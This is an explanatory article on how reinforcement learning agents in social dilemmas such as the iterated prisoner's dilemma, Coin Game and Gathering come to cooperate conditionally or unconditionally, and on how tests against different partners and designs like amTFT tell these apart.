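# Conditional and unconditional cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments

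## The question and how an experiment can answer it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that selects actions based on what it has observed, to collect more reward. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher γ gives future rewards more weight.

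In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. This is harder than single-agent learning because whenever one agent improves, the environment changes for the others. If all agents share one reward, they form a team, and if their rewards sum to zero, they are rivals. In mixed-motive games, which fall between these cases, each agent has its own reward and can gain by working with the others or at their expense. Some agents trained in these games end up cooperating, but it is much less obvious what kind of cooperation they have learned. An agent may be returning its partner's cooperation, cooperating whatever the partner does, or cooperating only with partners able to retaliate.

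The games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

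Repeating the game over many rounds, as in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, lets a player respond to the partner's earlier moves. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to a computer tournament of this game, and the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants all knew the first result. Axelrod attributed the success of such strategies to four properties: they don't start unnecessary conflict, they respond to a defection, they forgive afterwards, and they are easy for a partner to understand.

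Tit-for-tat was written by hand, which leaves open whether an agent could learn a similar strategy. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) examines how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation, resist exploitation, and get a partner that would otherwise defect to cooperate. An agent that cooperates with everyone can do only the first of these, and only with a willing partner.

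### From single moves to simulated worlds

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single action. Outside such games, it usually involves a series of actions. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of single actions. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a game played over many steps in which researchers can identify a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies whose long-run payoffs form a dilemma. Identifying these sets takes some judgement because cooperativeness comes in degrees. The researcher has to choose a measure, such as how aggressively an agent behaves, and set cut-offs on it.

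Their payoff conditions are broader than the everyday definition of a dilemma. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, being exploited, and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Agents must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one), fear (mutual defection pays more than being exploited), or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear. These differences matter a good deal when interpreting an agent's behavior in these games.

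Five games besides the iterated prisoner's dilemma recur in the experiments.

The Coin Game comes from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018). Two players move around a room collecting coins, each in one player's colour. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points, so cooperating means leaving the partner's coins alone.

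*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes Cleanup, a public goods problem for five players who earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in the aquifer that feeds the orchard, and apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean. Each player would rather pick apples while the others clean.

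Harvest, from the same work, is a commons problem. Apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby, and once players have eaten every apple in a patch, none grow back there. Cooperating means leaving some apples uneaten, but a player has less reason to do so when a neighbour may take the last one anyway.

In Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which pays well only if both hunt, and foraging, which pays a smaller amount for certain. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) set the payoffs at 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and varied the lower payoff for hunting alone. Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. A little doubt about whether the partner will hunt can lead learners to forage.

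In the game of Chicken, players get their lowest payoff when both defect. *Melting Pot 2.0* by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), a collection of simulated worlds and test partners, includes a version in which two "doves" (cooperators) get 3 each and two "hawks" (defectors) get 0. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2.

A player who hunts with a willing partner in Stag Hunt is taking the best available payoff. A player who stays a dove against a committed hawk gets 2 instead of 0, so this apparent generosity towards a defector is also in the player's own interest. The prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game are better tests of unconditional cooperation, because cooperating with a committed defector in those games always lowers the player's own payoff.

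Another practical difficulty with simulated worlds is that nobody can tell in advance whether a game like Cleanup is a dilemma, so Hughes and colleagues checked by experiment. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean, which forced those agents to free-ride, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cooperation. In Harvest, they blocked some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. They then compared what a cooperator and a free-rider earned as the number of other cooperators changed, and found that both games were dilemmas.

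Memory is another difficulty, because an agent can reward past cooperation only if it has some record of it. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent playing the Coin Game from the current screen image alone cannot sustain cooperation by reciprocity, since the image doesn't show what the partner did earlier. If such an agent cooperates, the researcher knows that it is not reciprocating.

### Five partners

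The most direct way to find out what kind of cooperation an agent has learned is to change its partner and observe how it behaves. Five partners are enough: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays tit-for-tat, a naive learner, and a copy of the agent. A naive learner improves its own reward step by step and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself or with the agents it was trained alongside.

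Conditional cooperation, or reciprocity, means cooperating with partners who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not. Unconditional cooperation means cooperating whatever the partner does, even if this leaves one persistently worse off. Exploitation means defecting against a partner who goes on cooperating. An agent that defected against everyone would also exploit, but it would be easy to spot. The exploiter in the table is harder to spot because it cooperates when defection would bring retaliation and defects otherwise.

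| Partner | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Defects after the first round | Cooperates | Defects |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates, if the future matters enough |
| Naive learner | Answers in kind, which can make cooperation pay for the learner | Cooperates while the learner learns to defect | Draws the learner into cooperating and takes advantage |
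| Copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates, if each can retaliate |

The rows for tit-for-tat and for a copy show only cooperation. Researchers get these rows with little extra work, since they usually train the agents by self-play. In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of tit-for-tat make exactly the same moves as two unconditional cooperators, and each player earns 300. Against a partner that always defects, the two strategies differ from the second round on. Tit-for-tat cooperates once, then defects, and finishes with 99. The unconditional cooperator finishes with 0, and its partner earns 500.

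The partner that always cooperates exposes the exploiter, who earns 500 with it, but cannot separate the reciprocator from the unconditional cooperator, who both earn 300. The two simplest partners are therefore enough to tell all three dispositions apart, at least when the dispositions are this clear-cut. A learned policy may well be less consistent, cooperating 80% of the time with one partner and 60% with another.

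Of the five partners, only the naive learner changes its behaviour through training. Against an unconditional cooperator, it learns to defect because defecting earns a reward of 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a reciprocator, defecting lowers its rewards in later rounds. An agent that accounts for this can go beyond reciprocity and practise extortion, making cooperation the learner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains.

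Forcing one player to defect once can make self-play more informative. Two unconditional cooperators keep cooperating. Two copies of tit-for-tat start taking turns defecting, each against a partner who has just returned to cooperation, and their average payoff drops from 3 to 2.5 a round. Agapiou and colleagues recommend forgiveness as a way out of such cycles. However, a network that hardly ever met a defection in training has had little chance to learn a response to one, so its behavior after the forced defection may be close to arbitrary.

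### A selfish agent facing tit-for-tat

A short calculation shows that an agent trained only on its own reward won't necessarily defect, and that its cooperation may need no special explanation. Suppose the agent plays against tit-for-tat in a game with no known last round. Tit-for-tat is always in one of two states, about to cooperate or about to defect, so only three plans are worth comparing.

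Cooperating forever earns 3 every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). Defecting forever earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). If we multiply both totals by (1 − γ), we find that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, that is, when γ is at least 1/2.

The agent can earn more by alternating between defection and cooperation than by defecting permanently. It defects, cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates, and defects again once tit-for-tat cooperates again. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3.

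At a discount factor of 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, permanent defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8, so a selfish agent should still defect every other round. At 0.9, the three plans are worth 30, 14 and about 26.3. Selfish reward alone supports cooperation with tit-for-tat when the discount factor is at least 2/3. This arithmetic underlies Axelrod's remark that altruism is not needed, because a successful strategy can draw cooperation even from an egoist.

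The two thresholds are a feature of these payoffs. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learners in the donation game, a simpler dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. A defector in this game saves the same cost whatever the partner does, so the two thresholds merge into one, c/b. A learner facing tit-for-tat drifts towards always cooperating above this threshold and towards always defecting below it, and does not settle on tit-for-tat in either case. Lerer and Peysakhovich also point out that the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. Reciprocity in one player thus tends to produce unconditional cooperation in the other, and an experimenter who looked only at the second player might call it generous.

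The calculation assumes that the game has no known end. If both players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Experiments still often use a fixed number of rounds. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used 100 rounds and judged this long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game were endless.

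The calculation also does not show that two selfish learners will learn to cooperate, because it assumes tit-for-tat from the start. Always defecting is also an equilibrium for the two players at every discount factor, and Lerer and Peysakhovich note that giving the agents a memory does not remove it.

### Reward, behaviour and concern

Discussions of cooperating agents often fail to distinguish between the reward used in training, the resulting behaviour, and the concern for others that people then attribute to the agent.

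The reward is a number that the designer chooses. It may be just the agent's own payoff in the game, or it may include more. Hughes and colleagues distinguish between the reward from the game and an internal reward added for training, and a designer can make an agent prosocial by counting the partner's payoff in its reward. Knowing the reward is not enough to predict the behaviour. Weis and colleagues trained agents on their own payoffs in every condition. Agents that met a varied pool of partners, and had to work out from play whom they were facing, learned to cooperate, while agents trained only against one other learner ended up in mutual defection.

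Pairing an agent with each of the five partners measures how it behaves, but concern is a claim about why it behaves that way. Roughly, an agent is concerned for its partner if the partner's payoff matters to its choices in itself, and not merely because a satisfied partner is more useful. No single row of the table can establish that an agent has this concern.

Cooperation with tit-for-tat cannot show that an agent is unselfish, since a selfish agent with a discount factor above 2/3 also cooperates. Cooperation with a partner that always cooperates seems to be better evidence, because defecting would bring 5 every round without retaliation, but the agent may not know this. Agapiou and colleagues observe that the partner could be a grim reciprocator, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, and that testing it is risky. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation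 is worth 30 with either partner, while permanent defection is worth 50 if the partner always cooperates and 14 if it is grim. A purely selfish agent therefore does better to cooperate whenever it puts the chance of a grim partner above 5/9, and its cooperation with a partner that never retaliates would then be caution.

Continuing to cooperate with a persistent defector is the most striking behaviour in the table and the easiest to read too much into. The agent may have no memory, or may never have met a defector in training. In some games, self-interest alone can sustain unconditional cooperation. Geng and colleagues analysed a game in which any defection puts the environment into a degraded state, where cooperation brings smaller benefits, and mutual cooperation restores it. The agents see the state of the environment but not what their partner did. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's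 own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4 in the good state and 2 in the degraded one. A player who defects against a steady cooperator then gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cooperating in both states is stable between two selfish learners for any discount factor above 1/2.

Retaliation is just as ambiguous, because an agent can have reason to retaliate whether it cares about its partner or only about itself. Some of the test partners in *Melting Pot 2.0* defect until somebody punishes them and then switch to tit-for-tat. In the Stag Hunt version, such a partner begins by foraging, which earns it 2 a round. If the agent punishes it by foraging too, the two can then hunt together and earn 4 each.

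To get closer to testing for concern for the partner, an experimenter has to vary the consequences of an action as well as the partner. In the Coin Game, the experimenter could remove the penalty the partner receives when the agent takes a coin of the partner's colour, while leaving the colours unchanged. An agent that had left those coins to spare its partner a loss would then have no reason to leave them, while one that had only learned to avoid the colour would keep avoiding it. However, an agent that had left the coins to avoid retaliation might also start collecting them, so the comparison is more informative if the partner demonstrably cannot retaliate and the agent has had enough experience to have learned this.

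## What self-interested learners do when trained together

In the simplest experiments, every agent's reward is its own payoff in the game, and all the agents learn at the same time. Nothing in this design encourages cooperation, so if the agents cooperate, the cause must be the game or the learning process.

Most of these experiments use Q-learning. For each action in each situation, the agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the discounted reward it can expect from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. It normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by acting at random. After each action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for the new situation. The learning rate sets how far the estimate moves.

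### Apples and wolves

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks, neural networks that compute Q-values from an image, in two simulated worlds. Each network learned separately, as a naive learner.

In the first world, Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back some time after they are picked. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits "tag" a player, who then disappears from the game for a while. Tagging earns no points, and its only use is to leave the tagger alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated frequent firing as defection and measured how often each agent fired while both players were present.

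The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed away, and trained agents for 40 million steps. Agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or removal was long, and stayed fairly peaceful when apples were plentiful or removal was short. The researchers call the removal time the cost of conflict, but a longer removal hurts only the tagged player and gives the tagger more time alone with the apples. Differences between the settings appeared early, and when further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

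In the second world, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The measure of cooperation was the average number of wolves present at a capture. This number rose with the bonus for a joint capture and with the radius. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

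Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More tagging | More lone hunting |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less tagging | Less lone hunting |
| Larger network | More tagging | Less lone hunting |

Network size had opposite effects in the two games, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to what is hard to learn in each. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival with a beam is difficult, while an agent can collect apples almost without regard to the other player. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language summary of the work, reports that agents with larger networks hit their rivals more often at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, the difficult skill is hunting together. If their explanation is right, extra capacity helped agents learn the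 harder behaviour in each game and did not make them more selfish.

Less intuitively, patient agents tagged more than impatient ones, because tagging takes time now and brings apples later. When apples were very abundant, however, even patient agents did not learn to tag, since one player could not have eaten them all anyway.

### A payoff table from trained networks

Leibo and colleagues needed the four payoffs of a two-by-two game to show that these worlds are social dilemmas, but they couldn't read these directly from a world with eight actions and 1,000 steps per episode. For Gathering, they treated networks trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They drew pairs from the two groups, let each pair play an episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of a table. They repeated this until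 the averages settled, for each combination of regrowth and removal times.

Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Defecting against a cooperator is tempting because the tagger gets the orchard to itself. Defecting is also better than cooperating against another defector, because two taggers keep removing each other and each gets some time alone. In Wolfpack, the same method revealed prisoner's dilemmas, games of Chicken and Stag Hunts, depending on the bonus and the radius.

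The algorithm and the reward rule stayed the same while the regrowth time changed, so these experiments are good evidence that scarcity caused the extra aggression. They are much weaker evidence about whether cooperation was conditional or unconditional, because the networks chose actions from the current view alone and a peaceful agent could not have been reciprocating.

To build the payoff tables, Leibo and colleagues did pair agents with partners from a different training environment, but they used these matches to measure rewards and did not report how an agent's firing changed with its partner. They do remark that a peaceful agent facing a tagger does not try to tag it back, which is why it scores so badly. This looks like unconditional cooperation, though probably of an uninteresting sort, because the agent had trained in an environment where tagging was hardly worth learning.

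### Why two naive learners stop cooperating

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents that remember the last round could in principle learn to reciprocate, but *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes its cooperative equilibria as notoriously hard to reach through self-interested learning. The difficulty comes from the order in which the two agents learn.

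At first both agents act more or less at random. Against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless of earlier moves, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 and defecting earns 3. Defecting doesn't reduce later rewards, because a random partner does not respond to it. At this stage, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 therefore has the same reason to defect as one with γ = 0.1.

So both agents start to defect more often. Once the partner cooperates only 10% of the time, cooperating earns 0.3 and defecting earns 1.4. The gap has narrowed, but defecting still earns more, and this remains true even if the partner's cooperation falls to zero.

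Only a partner that responds to the agent's last move, as tit-for-tat does, could stop the slide into mutual defection. Both learners easily learn to answer defection with defection, because they are learning to defect after every move. But they also stop returning cooperation, and they rarely get the experience that could teach them to return it again. Two players who choose at random both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, while two who each cooperate 10% of the time both cooperate in only 1% of rounds. By the time each agent reliably defects after defection, it defects just as reliably after cooperation, so its partner has no reason to change.

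Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive an exact threshold for this process in the donation game, where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. They describe a player by p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how conditional the player's cooperation is. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for players who always cooperate or always defect.

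If a learner raises its long-run rate of cooperation by some amount, its partner's rate changes by r times that amount, where r measures the partner's responsiveness. A partner that acts at random has an r of 0. Each extra unit of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by c and raises it by b × r through the partner's response, so a learner increases its payoff by cooperating more only when r is above c/b.

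Suppose b is 2 and c is 1, which puts the threshold at 1/2. Two identical learners start with p and q both at 0.5 and repeatedly take small steps in whatever direction raises their own payoff fastest. Both probabilities fall, but q falls faster, so the learners become somewhat reciprocal. By the time q is close to zero, however, p is only about 0.3, which is too little reciprocity to make cooperation worthwhile, and p keeps falling until both players always defect.

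This account assumes that both agents start out unresponsive and train only with each other, whereas Weis and colleagues trained agents with a varied pool of partners.

### Learning against tit-for-tat

A naive learner has a much easier task when its partner already reciprocates. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested Q-learners against tit-for-tat and other Q-learners. Barto (1996) describes the experiments in detail in the project's final report, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*. The payoffs were 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, one tenth of Axelrod's, so steady cooperation is again the best plan against tit-for-tat when the discount factor is above 2/3.

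Below that, alternation is best down to 1/4, and permanent defection is best at lower values. Sandholm and Crites tried values from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and ran 100 games of 100,000 rounds at each. In every game, the learners always defected at values up to 0.2, alternated from 0.25 to 0.65 and cooperated from 0.7 upwards.

Two learners seldom reached clear cooperation, even though a discount factor of 0.95 should have favoured it. Pairs that stored their Q-values in simple lookup tables did best. Some settled into lopsided cycles in which both players cooperated in one round and only one did in the next. In Axelrod's payoffs, the player who defects every other round averages 4 and its partner 1.5. The exploited partner still earns more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Pairs that included a recurrent neural network, which can carry information forward from earlier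 rounds, cooperated less. Barto suggests that the networks needed more examples, and so perhaps a longer period of exploration.

The randomness in the learners' choices shrank by 0.1% each round, and they stopped exploring once it fell below a fixed level. By that formula, exploration ended after only about 6,200 of the 300,000 rounds. In a comparison of learners with different inputs, slowing the decline in randomness tenfold tended to produce significantly more cooperation.

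### When learning noise helps

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied which parts of the learning process lead selfish agents to cooperate. They used a close relative of Q-learning and gave each agent a memory of one round. Earlier work had shown that two such learners that rarely explore can settle on only three strategies, with both playing the same one. The first is to always defect. The second is grim trigger, which with a one-round memory means cooperating only after a round in which both cooperated. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating after a round in which both made the same move and defecting otherwise. Tit-for-tat is not among them because a selfish learner whose partner plays tit-for-tat drifts away from playing it.

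Win-stay, lose-shift is the only one of the three strategies that cooperates robustly. If one player defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. Two grim-trigger players are likely to keep defecting after the same accident.

Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise from learning by using exact averages for each update instead of a sample of rounds. They started the agents from 250 random sets of Q-values. With a high discount factor, and with learning and exploration rates below about 0.1, win-stay, lose-shift emerged from at most 40–50% of these starting points. They then restored the noise by letting agents play a few thousand rounds with fixed strategies, update from that sample, and repeat. The share of 1,000 runs that reached win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80%. They hypothesize that chance errors in the estimates can knock a pair out of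 any of the three strategies, but do so least often for win-stay, lose-shift, so pairs accumulate there.

The results also depend on the other settings. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation, while a very low one slowed learning. Agents that updated after every round also ended up cooperating but needed around a million rounds, about ten times as many as agents that updated in batches. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites would have seen more cooperation with more rounds and more exploration.

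The payoffs cast some doubt on that suggestion. If two players use win-stay, lose-shift and one defects once, the defector gets 5, then 1 while both defect, and then mutual cooperation resumes. Cooperating in those two rounds would have earned 3 each time. Cooperation is better only if 3 + 3γ > 5 + γ, which requires a discount factor above 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is never stable between selfish learners with Axelrod's payoffs or the scaled-down version that Sandholm and Crites used. Barfuss and Meylahn used games with a smaller temptation to defect, in which a discount factor above roughly 0.5 or 0.25 was enough when exploration was rare. Longer runs in the 1996 experiments might have produced more cooperation through grim trigger, but probably not the more robust cooperation of win-stay, lose-shift.

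Geng and colleagues state the same conditions for the donation game. Grim trigger requires a discount factor above c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift requires one above c/(b − c). With a benefit b of 5 and a cost c of 1, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.25. In 100 simulated runs with a discount factor of 0.999, agents that began by always defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Sampling noise moved them away from defection, and the high discount factor kept them cooperating.

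Geng and colleagues find that learners escape defection faster with smaller batches, which make learning noisier. But they varied batch size directly only in a one-shot Stag Hunt, and Barfuss and Meylahn saw no consistent effect of batch size in the prisoner's dilemma.

Patience thus supports cooperation here, whereas in Gathering it made agents more aggressive. The two findings are compatible because a high discount factor gives more weight to an action's later consequences. Defecting against win-stay, lose-shift leads to a round of retaliation, while tagging a rival in Gathering gives the agent a period alone with the apples.

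The number of players also matters, although Leibo and colleagues kept it at two. Geng and colleagues analysed a public goods game in which players' contributions are multiplied and shared equally, and any defector may cause the environment to deteriorate. In a larger group, each player has less influence on the environment. With a multiplier of 2.8 in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one, and agents that hardly discount the future, their condition for stable cooperation can be met in groups of up to four. In simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

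### Other routes out of defection

Optimistic initial values can partly replace noise in leading learners to cooperate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied self-play in which one table of Q-values controls both players. If the initial values are suitably high, a learner that starts by always defecting repeatedly earns less than it estimated. Its estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls until it is lower than the estimate for cooperating. Both players use the same table, so they switch in the same round and neither cooperates alone. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation then falls too, and they arrive at win-stay, lose-shift. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for suitable payoffs, discount factors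 and learning rates, and observed similar behaviour in deep Q-networks. Two separate learners would not always switch together.

Differences in learning rate can also promote cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each playing the donation game with all the others, with c/b = 1/2. When everyone learned at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When learning rates varied widely, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. This happened because the slow learners were still returning cooperation at a high rate when the rest of the population had stopped forgiving, and by then there was enough reciprocity to make cooperation advantageous.

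Even agents without any memory of past rounds can end up cooperating. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) considers such learners when they estimate each action's value as the last payoff it brought. They explore very rarely, and try worse-looking actions less often. A single accidental defection is enough to end mutual cooperation, but mutual defection ends only if both learners happen to cooperate in the same round. Which state lasts depends on how unattractive these moves look to the learners. Cooperation prevails if the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is more than twice the loss from being exploited instead of defecting together. Axelrod's payoffs fall on the boundary, since the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, these learners would converge on cooperation.

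Geng and colleagues consider similar cooperation in a one-shot donation game an artefact of too little exploration. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the cooperation disappears once agents explore more than about 29% of the time.

### What these agents would do with another partner

A researcher can find out whether small agents like these cooperate conditionally by reading their tables, without running a test. A learner with a one-round memory has only four situations to respond to, and its table lists the response to each.

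Win-stay, lose-shift does not fit neatly into any of the three dispositions. With a copy of itself it cooperates, and it punishes a defection. Against a partner that always defects, it cooperates every other round, because it returns to cooperation after mutual defection. Over 100 rounds it earns 50 and its partner 300, whereas tit-for-tat would have limited the partner to 104. Against a partner that always cooperates, it cooperates until it defects once by accident. The players' moves then differ, so it defects again, and it keeps exploiting its partner until another accident. Play between two copies does not reveal this exploitation, because they recover smoothly from mistakes.

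Whether the memoryless learners count as unconditional cooperators depends on whether the experimenter leaves learning switched on during the test. With their Q-values frozen, they would cooperate with a permanent defector forever, but if they kept learning, the first few bad payoffs would turn them into defectors.

Agents' strategies can also change while their rate of cooperation stays high. Geng and colleagues had a population of agents learn to choose among 100 ready-made strategies instead of single moves. The population moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to generous tit-for-tat. After that, the most common strategy cycled among generous tit-for-tat, something close to always cooperating, and something close to the reverse of tit-for-tat, which cooperates after a defection and defects after cooperation. The rate of cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle.

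An experimenter cannot read a deep network's policy in Gathering or Wolfpack from a four-entry table. To test whether the agent's restraint depends on its partner, the experimenter would have to pair the same trained agent with one rival that never fires and another that fires constantly, and compare how often it fires at each. The agent would also need some memory of earlier steps and a training environment in which firing at rivals was worth learning.

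## Agents built to reciprocate

Selfish learners cooperate readily with tit-for-tat but seldom with each other, so an obvious remedy is to build reciprocity into one of the players. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, this can be done in one line of code, but the Coin Game has no single move for tit-for-tat to copy. A player who steps towards a coin of the other player's colour may be about to take it or may just be making a detour, and withholding cooperation also takes many steps. The designer therefore needs a way to measure defection and a rule for how long to retaliate.

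### Counting what the partner has gained

Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. (A Markov game is one in which the players' actions change the situation from step to step.) It works like this:

1. Before the game, the designer trains two sets of policies by self-play. Agents rewarded with their own payoffs learn a selfish policy, and agents rewarded with the sum of both payoffs learn a cooperative one.
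2. The agent begins with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner acts, the agent compares that action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place, and estimates how much the partner gained by the difference. It adds the gain to a running total, the partner's debit.
3. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent works out how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than it gained.
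4. The agent plays the selfish policy for that many steps, clears the debit and goes back to cooperating.

The gain in step 2 is Q(s, a) − Q(s, c), where s is the situation, a is what the partner did, c is what a cooperator would have done, and Q is the partner's expected return if both players cooperate from then on. The punishment in step 3 is the shortest one that makes the partner lose at least α times its debit, where α is a safety factor above 1.

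Suppose the agent and its partner have been cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and the partner defects once. The partner gets 5 instead of 3, so its debit is 2. In each round of mutual defection that follows, it gets 1 instead of 3 and so loses 2. Ignoring discounting, one such round would cancel the gain and leave the partner indifferent. With α at 1.5, the partner has to lose at least 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the agent defects for two rounds and then cooperates again. Over the three rounds, the partner earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, compared with 9 under steady cooperation.

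In the Coin Game, the same calculation has to cover a period of play. A player who takes one of its partner's coins gains 1 point. If both players then turn selfish and each picks up half the coins of each colour, a player can expect to gain 1 point for every two coins that appear and lose 1 point to the partner's thefts. Its expected score for every two coins falls from 1 to 0, so the punishment has to last roughly until two more coins have been collected, and somewhat longer with the safety factor. The number of steps this takes depends on the board, so the agent needs a learned value function or simulated games to set the length. These estimates are never exact, and the threshold on the debit keeps the agent from punishing every small error in them.

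Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in the Coin Game and in a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. Cooperating in this game means not trying to score, and the cooperative policy learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. They paired the agent with a cooperator, a defector and a copy of itself, which are three of the five partners described earlier. The agent kept up cooperation with cooperators and limited its losses against defectors. They also trained a selfish learner with a finished amTFT agent as its partner, and the learner came to cooperate.

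All this requires a lot of information. The designer must know both players' payoffs during training, and the agent must see what its partner does and be able to predict what each action would have led to.

### Watching one's own income

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, built an agent that decides whether to cooperate using only its own reward, so it can work without seeing its partner's actions. The agent has the same two policies as amTFT. It adds up its reward, cooperates while the total is above a threshold, and plays selfishly while it is below.

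The threshold lies between what the agent would have earned by now with a cooperator and what it would have earned by cooperating with a defector, usually close to the first. In a prisoner's dilemma where these payoffs are 3 and 0 points a round, a leniency of 10% sets the threshold at an average of 2.7 points a round. If the partner defects for the first ten rounds, the agent cooperates once, defects nine times and has 9 points. If the partner then starts cooperating, the agent keeps defecting and gets 5 points a round until its average is back above 2.7, which takes eight rounds. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare giving the agent these extra points to giving flowers as an apology.

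They proved two long-run guarantees. With a partner that always cooperates, both players earn the mutual-cooperation payoff on average. A partner whose play keeps the agent below its threshold earns no more than the mutual-defection payoff. Neither guarantee covers a partner that defects occasionally but keeps the agent just above the threshold. In the example, a partner that defects in slightly fewer than one round in ten earns almost 3.2 a round, while the agent earns about 2.7 and never retaliates. Lower leniency would leave less room for such defection but make false alarms more common.

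The proof also assumes that average rewards don't depend on how the game began. Harvest breaks this assumption within an episode because a patch that the players have emptied never recovers. An agent that waits for its income to fall may respond too late, when no patches are left to preserve by cooperating.

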